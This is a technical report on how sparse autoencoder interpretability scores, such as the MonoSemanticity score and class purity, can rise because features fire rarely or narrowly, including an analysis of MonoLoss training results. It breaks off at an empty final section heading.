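# How rare, narrow and dead features inflate interpretability scores, and which measures prevent it

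## Sparse autoencoders and the scores given to their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to split that activity into parts that a person can recognise and name, called features or latents. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. One SAE can have thousands or millions of features, so researchers rate them with automatic scores. Some scores measure the similarity of the inputs that activate a feature, and others measure how well a short written explanation predicts where the feature activates. These scores can rise because a feature has become a better detector of something the model represents, or because it activates less often.

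### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A language model computes a separate list for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each position in the list is a neuron. By the convention in Feldhus and Kopf's (2025) survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a neuron fires on an input when its value there is positive.

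Looking at the inputs that activate a single neuron often fails to show what a network represents, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The paper also describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on Korean text, on dialogue in English, on citations from academic writing and on HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to ask for a web page).

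The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction instead of its own neuron. (A concept here is any reusable unit of information, such as "dog" or "words of praise".) Two concepts interfere somewhat when both are present, but the interference stays low as long as each concept is absent from most inputs. Every neuron then helps represent many concepts, so the same neuron can respond to both cats and cars.

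Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since neurons can become polysemantic even when there are no more concepts than neurons. Bricken and colleagues show why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and sees four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A but can only give three tokens equal probability after the other contexts. Its average loss, the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.7.

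### What a sparse autoencoder does

If concepts lie along directions and not along neurons, the task is to find the directions. An SAE does this by learning to copy. It takes an activation vector *a* from the model, rewrites it as a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the two steps as

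$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The upper equation is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset, compares the result with one learned pattern per feature (the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$), and adds a bias that sets how strong a match has to be. The function σ then sets the weak matches to zero. In the simplest SAEs, σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In TopK SAEs, it keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The result *f* is the sparse code, which lists each feature's activation on this input.

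The lower equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the model's activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active feature's column by that feature's activation and adds the results. A vector that was hard to read becomes a short sum, such as 3.1 times one direction plus 0.8 times another.

Training reduces the squared error between *a* and its copy *â* while keeping the code sparse, either with a penalty on the size of the activations or with the TopK rule. Sparsity is needed because a dictionary normally has more columns than the activation vector has entries, so infinitely many combinations of columns would rebuild the same vector. The pressure for sparsity favours combinations that use few features. Researchers hope that these features correspond to concepts, so that one fires on Arabic script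 and another on DNA sequences, but nobody supplies labels during training, and nothing in the training objective refers to meaning. Some authors also use "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. In this report, a feature is always a unit of the SAE, and a concept is what that unit may or may not detect.

A feature fires on an input when its activation is above zero. Its firing frequency is the share of inputs (tokens or images) on which it fires, and a feature that never fires on a given sample is dead on that sample. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. The firing frequencies of all the features add up to L0, so the average firing frequency is L0 divided by the number of features. At the same L0, features in a wider dictionary therefore fire less often on average, whatever they detect. With an L0 of 64, for example, the average firing frequency is 0.39% in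 an SAE with 16,384 features and 0.024% in one with 262,144.

Reconstruction measures how good the copy is. The common measure is the share of variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|^2}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}$$

where the variance is the average squared distance of the activation vectors from their mean. A perfect copy has an R² of 1, and an SAE that always returned the mean vector would have an R² of 0. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, report the complementary number: the error divided by the error of always predicting the mean.

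### Two kinds of interpretability score

R² and L0 describe the SAE as a whole and don't measure whether any individual feature is meaningful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has labels for the internal features of a language model, so researchers have to rely on proxies. *DECODE* (2026) puts the typical dictionary at 16,384 to 262,144 features and calls manual inspection infeasible.

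Coherence scores measure how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to one another. A feature activated only by images of parrots gets a high score, while one activated by images of mobile phones and rulers gets a low one. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced one such score, the MonoSemanticity score. A separate vision model turns each image into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of these vectors, with more weight on pairs of images that activate the feature strongly. It is meant for finding the features that are easiest to interpret, comparing whole SAEs by aggregating over their features, and choosing features for steering, which means changing a model's output by setting a feature's activation by hand. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) introduced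 a score that does not need a separate vision model. It treats two images as similar when they activate largely the same SAE features.

To produce an automated interpretability score, a language model reads texts on which a feature fires and writes an explanation, for example "legal clauses". A language model given only this explanation then predicts which other texts the feature fires on, and the score measures how often it is right. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They propose using the scores to judge how far to trust a particular explanation, to improve the way explanations are written and, in aggregate, to identify a poor SAE. However, a low score may be due to either the feature or the explanation.

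Other scores measure how the model's output changes when a feature is altered. They assess what the feature causes, which is separate from what it detects.

Coherence scores and automated scores both start from the inputs that activate a feature. Coherence scores use only those inputs, while automated scores use an explanation derived from them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, object that these inputs don't show where a feature fails to fire. In their example, every text that activates a feature is a harmful request. Those texts can't establish that the feature fires on harmful requests in general, because they don't include the requests it missed.

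### Precision and recall

Precision and recall, two measures used to evaluate classifiers and search engines, can also be applied to features. A feature's precision is the share of the inputs it fires on that contain the concept. Its recall is the share of the inputs containing the concept that it fires on. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a dog, and a feature fires on 80 of those and on 20 others. Its precision is 80%, because 80 of the 100 images it fires on show a dog, and its recall is also 80%, because it fires on 80 of the 100 dog images. The two are equal only because the feature fires on as many images as there are dog images. If it instead fired on 40 dog images and 10 others, its precision would still be 80%, but its recall would fall to 40%.

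A simple identity connects both measures to firing frequency. The share of inputs on which the feature fires and the concept is present equals precision times firing frequency, and it also equals recall times the frequency of the concept. Therefore

$$\text{recall} = \text{precision} \times \frac{\text{firing frequency}}{\text{concept frequency}}$$

For a given concept and a given precision, recall falls in exact proportion to firing frequency.

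Papers define precision and recall in opposite ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the feature as the detector and the concept as the truth, as in the dog example. Bricken and colleagues do the same but call precision "specificity" (when the feature is on, the context is usually present) and recall "sensitivity" (when the context is present, the feature is usually on). Other authors treat the feature's firing as the truth and measure how well the explanation predicts it, which swaps false positives with false negatives and precision with recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe this swap in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* and attribute conflicting definitions in the literature to it. In their main text, "recall" means the probability that the concept is present given that the neuron is active, which is precision in the dog example.

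Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and whose explanation is just "stop". They say the explanation has good recall, because it covers every case in which the feature fires, but poor precision, because it also often predicts firing when the feature doesn't fire. Treated as a detector of "stop", the feature has high precision and low recall. From here on, precision and recall always describe the feature, and the two names are swapped in figures taken from papers that use the opposite convention.

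### Rare features and narrow features

A feature can fire rarely because its concept is rare. If 5 of 1,000 medical images show a rare disease and a feature fires on exactly those five, it is inactive on 99.5% of the images but detects every case. In a real example from Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script made up just 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, so a faithful and precise detector of it must also fire rarely.

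A feature can also fire rarely because it is narrow, meaning it fires on only a small part of the inputs that contain its concept. Suppose the 100 dog images include five near-identical photographs of one animal, and a "dog" feature fires only on those five. It has the same firing frequency and perfect precision as the disease detector, but it misses the other 95 dog images.

| Feature, on 1,000 images | Images with the concept | Fires on, with concept | Fires on, without | Firing frequency | Precision | Recall |
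|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, first example | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Dog, firing half as often | 100 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 80% | 40% |
| Rare disease | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Dog, five near-identical photographs | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 5% |

The last feature does detect that one photograph perfectly, though not dogs, so a feature is narrow only relative to the concept people assign to it. But people who see five pictures of a dog will probably write "dog", and they will then expect the feature to be active wherever the model deals with a dog. Tian and colleagues point out that studying a feature that fires on all harmful requests can reveal how the model handles such requests in general, while studying one that fires on only a few mostly reveals how the model handles those few. The cases a feature misses may not form a category that a person would recognize.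 For example, Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that can fail to fire on "short" because a separate feature for that word is active instead.

The inputs that activate a narrow feature do not show that it is narrow. Suppose a feature fires on only five near-identical photographs out of a hundred varied images of dogs. Those five resemble one another more closely than the full hundred do, so the narrow feature can score higher on a similarity measure than one that fires on every dog. It is also easy to explain, since a few words about the animal and its surroundings will distinguish those five images from almost any random selection. It differs from the disease detector in that it does not fire on the other 95 dog images.

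An interpretability score can therefore rise because the features explain more of what the model represents, or only because they fire less. For example, a dog feature may score higher because it no longer fires on cats, or because it no longer fires on most dogs. The average over a whole dictionary can also rise because poor features have stopped firing and are no longer counted, or because many trivial features outweigh a few important ones in the average.

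## Why a coherence score rises when a feature fires on fewer inputs

The MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of inputs that activate a feature. An average does not depend on how many pairs it includes, so a feature that fires on fewer inputs can score higher if the remaining inputs resemble one another more than the original set did. This is true whether the dropped inputs were mistakes or correct detections.

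### Calculating the score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* calculates the score on images that the SAE did not see in training, such as the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For each feature, the calculation has three steps:

1. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result for image *i* its weight, $w_i$.
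2. Turn every image into a vector with a separate vision model, called the encoder, and take the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of each pair of vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
3. Average the similarities over all pairs of different images, giving each pair the weight $w_i w_j$.

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j}$$

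A pair of images has weight only if the feature fires on both. Images on which it does not fire therefore do not affect the score, even if they show the concept. The formula also has no term for the number of images on which the feature fires.

The paper calls the score a weighted average, but its printed formula divides by the number of all pairs instead of by the sum of the weights. Its results fit only the weighted average, because some features score 1.00. Under the printed formula, that would require every image in the set to activate the feature fully and to look the same to the encoder. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides by the sum of the weights, as above.

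### What happens when a feature drops an input

The effect is easiest to see when all the activations are equal, so that the score is a plain mean. Suppose a feature fires on *n* images with a mean pairwise similarity of *S*, and let $s_i$ be the mean similarity of image *i* to the other *n* − 1. Counting each pair in both directions, the similarities add up to $n(n-1)S$, and the pairs that include image *i* contribute $2(n-1)s_i$ of this. If the feature stops firing on image *i*, $(n-1)(n-2)$ pairs remain, and the new score is

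$$S' = \frac{n(n-1)S - 2(n-1)s_i}{(n-1)(n-2)} = \frac{nS - 2s_i}{n-2}$$

Dropping image $i$ changes the score by $S' - S = 2(S - s_i)/(n-2)$, so the score rises exactly when $s_i$ is below *S*. The values of $s_i$ average to *S*, so unless they are all equal, at least one is below *S*, and dropping that image raises the score. The same argument applies to the remaining images until only two are left. No set of images can have a mean similarity above that of its most similar pair, so the feature with the highest possible score fires only on those two images. With a single image there are no pairs and the score is undefined, in which case the algorithm in *MonoLoss* returns zero.

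When activations are unequal, the score can rise while the feature still fires on all the same images. This happens when its activation weakens on an image whose average similarity to the others, weighted by their activations, is below the current score.

As an example, take 1,000 images, of which 60 show dogs. A feature fires on all 60 dogs and on 40 unrelated images. The average similarity is 0.8 between two dogs and 0.2 for every other kind of pair. Of the 4,950 pairs, 1,770 consist of two dogs, so the score is

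$$\frac{1770 \times 0.8 + 3180 \times 0.2}{4950} \approx 0.41$$

If the feature fires on the 60 dogs alone, its score is 0.80. This is a real improvement, because the feature no longer fires on other images by mistake and still fires on every dog. Suppose instead that six of the dog photographs are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.95, and the feature fires only on these. Its score rises to 0.95, but its recall falls to one tenth.

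As long as the set contains many mistakes, removing them raises the score. Dropping one unrelated image from the original 100 raises it from 0.415 to 0.419, while dropping a typical dog lowers it to 0.412. The problem is that once the mistakes are gone, the only way to raise the score further is to drop the less typical dogs.

A broad concept has a lower maximum score than a specific one, because even a perfect detector of animals cannot score above the average similarity of animals to one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* includes a test of a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plant and animal species. In this design, the first few features must reconstruct the activations without help from the rest, and they tend to be more general. The mean score rose from 0.06 for the first level of features to 0.24 for the last, and the last level's features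 also fired on more closely related species.

SAEs that allow fewer active features per image also score higher in that paper. The mean score rose from 0.07 at an L0 of about 50 to 0.37 at an L0 of about 1. The paper concludes that stricter sparsity gives more monosemantic features. But in a dictionary of fixed size, lowering L0 this much also cuts the average feature's firing rate by a factor of more than fifty, so the scores alone are not enough to tell how much of the rise comes from cleaner features and how much from narrower ones. The paper does not recommend the sparsest setting, because reconstruction gets worse.

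### Dividing by all pairs

The printed formula, with all pairs in the denominator, reverses the effect. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used this version to compare three types of SAE on three vision models and three image collections. On average, about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of the three types' features were active on an image patch. In all nine combinations of model and collection, types with more active features had higher mean scores.

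This version penalises narrow features, but it also penalises almost any reduction in firing. In the dog example, the score falls from 0.0041 to 0.0028 when the feature stops making its 40 mistakes, because even unrelated images have a similarity of 0.2, which adds to the total. Detectors of rare concepts also score close to zero, however good they are.

The mean scores in the study ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106. Chiaburu and colleagues compare these with scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the original paper, and note that their own SAEs work on image patches instead of whole images. The different denominator could produce a gap this large even if the features did not differ. Chiaburu and colleagues also found no strong correlation between the score and an automated interpretability score, but that result applies only to this version of the formula.

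### Other measures with the same property

The Tversky Monosemanticity Score, from *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, uses the SAE itself in place of the encoder. It represents each image by its active features, those whose activation exceeds their training average. The similarity of two images is the number of active features they share divided by the number active on at least one of them (the Jaccard index). If one image activates features 1, 2 and 3 and another activates 2, 3 and 4, their similarity is 2/4. A feature's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it, using at most 1,000 randomly chosen pairs.

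This score is also a plain mean over pairs of active inputs, so the derivation above applies with the Jaccard index in place of cosine similarity. Dropping an image with below-average overlap raises the score, whatever the image shows. The paper suggests checking for degenerate cases by measuring the variance of the model's activation vectors across the images that activate a feature. But this variance also falls when a feature fires only on its most similar images, so the check would not detect a narrow feature.

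The Tversky score is also linked to sparsity because two images that activate the same feature always share at least that feature. If at most *K* features are active on each image, the two images' similarity is at least 1/(2*K* − 1), which is 0.053 for *K* = 10 and 0.008 for *K* = 64. This minimum may partly explain why the paper found higher scores for TopK SAEs with *K* = 10 than for those with larger *K*.

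Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues define class purity, which requires labelled images, as the share of a feature's activating images that belong to the most common class among them. This is the feature's precision as a detector of that class. A feature that fires on a single image has a purity of 100%, whereas the MonoSemanticity score at least penalizes that case.

The table applies these measures to the dog example, with the 40 unrelated images all from different classes.

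| The feature fires on | MonoSemanticity score | Same, divided by all pairs | Class purity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dogs and 40 other images | 0.41 | 0.0041 | 60% | 100% |
| 60 dogs | 0.80 | 0.0028 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 near-identical dogs | 0.95 | 0.00003 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 dog | 0 (no pairs) | 0 | 100% | 1.7% |

### Scores from few inputs are noisy

The score of a feature that fires on 100 images is based on 4,950 pairs, while the score of a feature that fires on two images is based on a single pair, which may be similar or dissimilar by luck. Suppose features fire on images at random, and the similarity of a random pair has a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the scores is then 0.1 for features with two images, and between 0.0014 and 0.014 for features with 100 images, depending on how much the pairs that share an image vary together. Rarity spreads out the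 scores of these random features without raising their average, so in a ranking of thousands of features, the rare ones will be overrepresented at both the top and the bottom.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports this kind of spread in two types of SAE, trained at several dictionary widths on five layers of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. In the narrowest SAEs, which had as many features as the layer had neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86. In SAEs 64 times as wide, the best feature scored 1.00 in all ten combinations of type and layer, while the worst scored between −0.10 and −0.14. The mean hardly changed. For one type on the last layer, it went from 0.12 to 0.13.

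Features in the wide SAEs each fire on far fewer images. For that last layer, L0 and the number of features imply that the average feature fires on about 1,300 of the 50,000 validation images in the narrow SAE and about 23 in the wide one. Many must fire on even fewer.

The lowest scores can come only from features that fire on very few images. If *n* vectors of length 1 have a mean pairwise similarity of *S*, the squared length of their sum is $n + n(n-1)S$. This cannot be negative, so *S* cannot be below −1/(*n* − 1). With equal activations, a feature can therefore score −0.10 only if it fires on at most 11 images, and −0.14 only if it fires on at most 8. With unequal activations, the same limit holds if *n* is replaced by the effective number of images, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which gives less weight to images with weak activations. High scores do not limit the number of images in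 this way, since a feature could fire on many images that all look alike. But a score of 1.00 means that the images with most of the weight are almost indistinguishable to the encoder, and small groups of such images are easier to find than large ones.

Class purity has a stronger bias, because it tends to be higher when a feature fires on fewer images. If a feature fires on *n* images, at least one belongs to the most common class among them, so purity is at least 1/*n*. A feature that fires on two random images has a purity of at least 50%, while one that fires at random on thousands of images from 1,000 equally common classes will have a purity close to 0.1%.

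*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* tests the stability of the Tversky score on one SAE. Over ten runs with different random pairs, the mean score stayed at 0.084, with a standard deviation of about 0.00001 when using up to 1,000 pairs per feature. Sampling pairs therefore adds little noise to the mean over all features, but the test doesn't show whether the score of a single rare feature is reliable. A feature that fires on five images has only ten pairs, so every run uses the same ten. Checking whether its score is due to chance would require new images.

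### The chance level depends on the encoder

Even unrelated images can have a high cosine similarity, because some encoders give all images vectors that point in roughly the same direction. The same paper found that the mean similarity between images in a varied collection was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model of images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3, which is trained on images alone. A feature that fired at random would score about the same as the encoder's mean, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance with CLIP but far above chance with DINOv3.

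The choice of encoder can also change an SAE's score even when its features stay the same. One SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* has a mean score of 0.21 with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and 0.63 with a small version of CLIP. The chance levels are about 0.01 and 0.48. Subtracting the chance level from each score and dividing by 1 minus the chance level gives about 0.20 and 0.29. This makes encoders easier to compare, but it does not correct for narrow features.

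CLIP's own neurons, before any SAE is applied, also score at those chance levels. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the last-layer neurons average 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. A neuron has some activation on nearly every image, and after rescaling nearly every image has a positive weight. Its score is therefore close to the average similarity of all pairs, even if the images that activate it most strongly have a lot in common. The paper reports that about 90% of SAE features score higher than the original neurons, even in an SAE with no more features than the layer has neurons. Part of that advantage comes from being inactive on most images, which SAE training enforces.

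### What the score is meant to measure

The score still measures purity, as it was designed to do. The paper that introduced it defines monosemanticity as the similarity of the inputs that activate a feature, which is what the score measures. Marking a feature down just for firing rarely would also be a mistake, because a good detector of a rare concept, such as the rare disease in the earlier example, has to fire rarely.

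Some evidence suggests that coherence is also informative about an SAE as a whole. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* trained simple classifiers on the features of 18 SAEs for each of three vision models, then switched off the feature that mattered most for a class. Accuracy on that class fell further in SAEs with a higher mean Tversky score, with correlations of 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. However, SAEs with fewer active features per image tended to score higher and lose more accuracy, so sparsity may account for much of the correlation.

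The MonoSemanticity score also matches human judgement on the question annotators were asked. For each of 1,000 pairs of features, three annotators saw the 16 images that activated each feature most strongly and chose the set whose images were more alike and more clearly about a single thing. When the two scores, calculated with DINOv2, differed by less than 0.1, the majority chose the feature with the higher score in 56% of cases, little better than chance. This rose to 81% for differences of 0.3 to 0.4 and to 100% for differences of 0.8 to 0.9.

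The annotators did not see the images that activated a feature weakly or the ones it missed. They therefore could not have told a feature that fires only on 16 similar photographs of dogs from one that detects every dog but responds most strongly to those 16. The study supports the score as a measure of how alike a feature's top images look, but it does not show whether the feature is a good detector of what those images contain.

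Treating the score as a measure of overall quality is a mistake, though one encouraged by the original proposal to compare whole SAEs by their aggregated scores. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2026) provides a small example. It compares ways of training SAEs on images and text by plotting the features' scores from highest to lowest, and concludes that its method produces more coherent features. That may well be right, and the paper's main evidence comes from reconstruction and retrieval tests. But the paper doesn't report firing frequencies or recall with the plot, which could look the same if the features had only become narrower.

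## What happened when coherence was made a training objective

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues added a term called MonoLoss, based on the MonoSemanticity score, to the training loss of SAEs for image models. The features became much more coherent, and most of the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as before. Dead features cannot explain the largest gains. But they did not measure how many correct inputs the features stopped detecting, so part of the improvement may have come from features becoming narrower.

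### Turning the score into a loss

Calculating the score directly means comparing every pair of images, which is about 1.25 billion pairs for 50,000 images. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a way to get the same number without comparing pairs. Let $h_i$ be the encoder's vector for image *i*, scaled to length 1, so that the similarity $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of $h_i$ and $h_j$. Then

$$\Big\|\sum_i w_i h_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j s_{ij}$$

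The last sum is the numerator of the score. Expanding $(\sum_i w_i)^2$ in the same way gives the denominator, so

$$\text{score} = \frac{\big\|\sum_i w_i h_i\big\|^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}$$

Each of these sums takes a single pass through the images. For 65,536 images, the calculation took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

During training, the score comes from one batch of 2,048 images at a time. The full loss is

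$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda\Big(1 - \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \text{score}_k\Big)$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the SAE's usual loss, λ sets the weight of the new term, and *K* is the set of features active in the batch. A feature that fires on fewer than two of the 2,048 images has no pairs to compare, so the average leaves it out. The new term made each pass through the training data only 4% slower.

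### Three ways to lower the loss

Training for coherence is meant to work by regrouping the images that a feature fires on. The feature's encoder weights shift until it fires on a more coherent set, such as polar bears instead of a mixture of polar bears, sports and food. The feature doesn't have to fire less often for this to happen.

A feature can also raise its score, and so lower the loss, by dropping its least typical images. MonoLoss weakens the feature's response to images with below-average similarity to the rest, whether those are mistakes or correct detections, and strengthens its response to the others. Once an activation reaches zero, ReLU and TopK pass no gradient for that image. MonoLoss can therefore push an image out of a feature's set directly, but a missed image can enter only when updates driven by other images change the feature's encoder weights.

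Finally, the loss falls when a feature with a below-average score stops firing. If 100 active features have a mean score of 0.500 and one that scores 0.1 stops firing, the mean of the other 99 is 0.504. The gradient does not push towards this, because it treats the set of active features as fixed. But a feature that fires on fewer and fewer images can still end up firing on none, and the loss has no penalty for that.

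Computing MonoLoss in batches limits this narrowing. The loss can affect a feature only when two or more images in a batch activate it, which happens in about a quarter of batches for a feature that fires on one image in 2,048. A feature that fires on just two near-identical images in the whole dataset would almost never have both in the same batch.

### The gains

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 features on whole-image vectors from CLIP, SigLIP2 (another model of images and text) and a supervised ViT, which learned from labelled images. They used images from Open Images and ImageNet, and four types of SAE: TopK; BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch at once; JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature; and a plain ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty. They trained each SAE with and without MonoLoss, using a single random seed.

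The mean score rose in 23 of the 24 combinations. The change in R² ranged from a gain of 0.3 percentage points to a loss of 5. BatchTopK had some of the largest gains:

| BatchTopK SAE on | Mean score, Open Images | R², Open Images | Class purity, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.361 → 0.514 | 0.786 → 0.781 | 0.144 → 0.462 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.445 → 0.554 | 0.759 → 0.756 | 0.233 → 0.326 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.137 → 0.424 | 0.678 → 0.645 | 0.152 → 0.723 |

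The higher score is unsurprising, because the SAEs were trained to raise it. Class purity is a more independent check because it uses ImageNet's labels, which the loss did not use. Class purity rose for all 12 combinations of SAE type and image model.

The example images also show real improvements in precision. Without MonoLoss, one feature of the CLIP SAE responded most strongly to polar bears and ice, but its weaker activations included sports and food. With MonoLoss, the feature at the same position in the dictionary responded mostly to polar bears and other bears, even at its weakest. Some features still responded to broad subjects, such as dogs or coastal landscapes. But the examples include only images that activate a feature, so they don't show any bears or dogs it missed.

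### Do dead features explain the gains?

The training loss leaves out features that are inactive in a batch, but the reported mean score covers all 8,192 features and counts those without a valid score as zero. A feature that dies lowers this mean, so the rise from 0.361 to 0.514 on CLIP cannot come from leaving out poor features. If some features died, the others improved by more than the mean did. For example, if 10% scored zero, the rest would average 0.571.

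Class purity is an average over active features only, so it can rise when features with low purity die. But if every surviving feature kept its old purity, at least 79% of the features would have to die for the mean on the supervised ViT to rise from 0.152 to 0.723, since the survivors' purities cannot add up to more than the original total. The corresponding minimum is 69% for CLIP and 29% for SigLIP2.

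Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested several values of λ with BatchTopK and plotted every feature's score. On SigLIP2, the scores of nearly 40% of features fell to zero at the strongest setting, λ = 0.0007. Some of these features may not be dead, because a feature that fires on only one test image also scores zero. The main SigLIP2 results used much weaker settings, 0.0002 on Open Images and 0.0001 on ImageNet, so the 40% figure does not apply to them.

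On the supervised ViT, few features fell to zero even at λ = 0.0007, the value used for its main Open Images result, so dead features cannot explain the large gains there. They are also unlikely to explain most of the gain on CLIP. Some CLIP features fell to zero as λ increased, but in the SAE trained on Open Images, even the feature ranked 6,015th by score still fired. At least 73% of the features were therefore active, whereas at most 31% could have been active if dead features alone explained the gain in purity. Settling the question for SigLIP2 would require the number of active features in the main runs, which the study does not report.

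### Signs of narrowing

The clearest signs of narrowing come from an experiment without SAEs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, ResNet-50 and a small CLIP model, to classify images, adding MonoLoss to the classification loss. When they applied MonoLoss to the model's existing features, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They suspected that the last layer was unsuitable because its original training had not encouraged monosemantic features, so they inserted a new layer before the classifier and applied MonoLoss to that layer's units.

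In ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the unit at a certain rank by score fired on 2,837 images without MonoLoss, including frogs, ships and aeroplanes. With MonoLoss, the unit at the same rank fired on only 73 images, and the examples shown are all horses. This is evidence of selectivity, as Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues say, but the unit misses most horses. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 horses in its test set and 5,000 in its training set, so the unit's recall for horses is at most 7.3%. The two units share only a rank, so the comparison does not show a single unit losing 97% of its images.

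Another example compares units at the same position in two versions of the CLIP model, one without MonoLoss and one with it. The first unit fired on 6,181 images and the second on 51, but the score rose only from 0.795 to 0.848. Most of the 51 images show brown animals.

Both examples were chosen for display, so they may not be typical. Fine-tuning also doesn't have to reconstruct the activations or use a set number of features, whereas many of the SAEs must do both.

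### How a fixed firing budget limits narrowing

The TopK rule keeps *k* features active on every image, so features cannot all fire less often. With 64 of 8,192 features active, each feature fires on an average of 0.78% of images, whatever the weight of MonoLoss. If 40% of the features die, the remaining 4,915 must fire on an average of 1.3% of images.

For BatchTopK, this argument depends on the definition of *k*, which is almost certainly an average of 64 activations per image. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues describe it as 64 activations per batch, across all images, but they used the code from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024). *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* defines the rule as keeping the *n* × *k* largest activations in a batch of *n* images. A limit of 64 per batch would also leave at least 1,984 of the 2,048 images with no active features. Those images would all be reconstructed as the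 same constant vector, which is incompatible with an R² of 0.78.

The limit is weaker for BatchTopK than for TopK. After training, BatchTopK replaces the budget with a fixed activation threshold, so the average number of active features per image can differ from 64 on new images. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have no fixed budget, and the study does not report how many of their features were active with and without MonoLoss.

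A smaller budget can raise the score on its own. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same three models and two image collections, also with 8,192 features. For the supervised ViT on ImageNet, halving *k* from 64 to 32 raised the mean score from 0.239 to 0.346 without any coherence training. Some of the gain from MonoLoss in the SAEs without a fixed budget could therefore come from features firing less often.

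Even a strict budget fixes only the average frequency, so many features can become rare if a few others fire more often. The purity results imply that features fire at very uneven rates. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of its 1,000 classes, so a feature can fire on at most 50 images of its most common class, and 8,192 features can have at most 409,600 such activations in total. A TopK SAE with *k* = 64 produces 3.2 million activations on the 50,000 images, so at most 12.8% of them can be on images from the active feature's most common class. If all features fired equally often, their mean purity could not exceed 12.8%.

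MonoLoss raised the mean purity of the TopK SAE on the supervised ViT from 12.8% to 43.1%, but at least 87% of all activations were still on images outside the feature's most common class. Both figures are possible only if many features fire rarely and mostly on one class, while others fire often, on many classes, and account for most activations.

These rare features need not be narrow, since a perfect detector of one ImageNet class would fire on only 0.1% of the images.

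### The missing measurement

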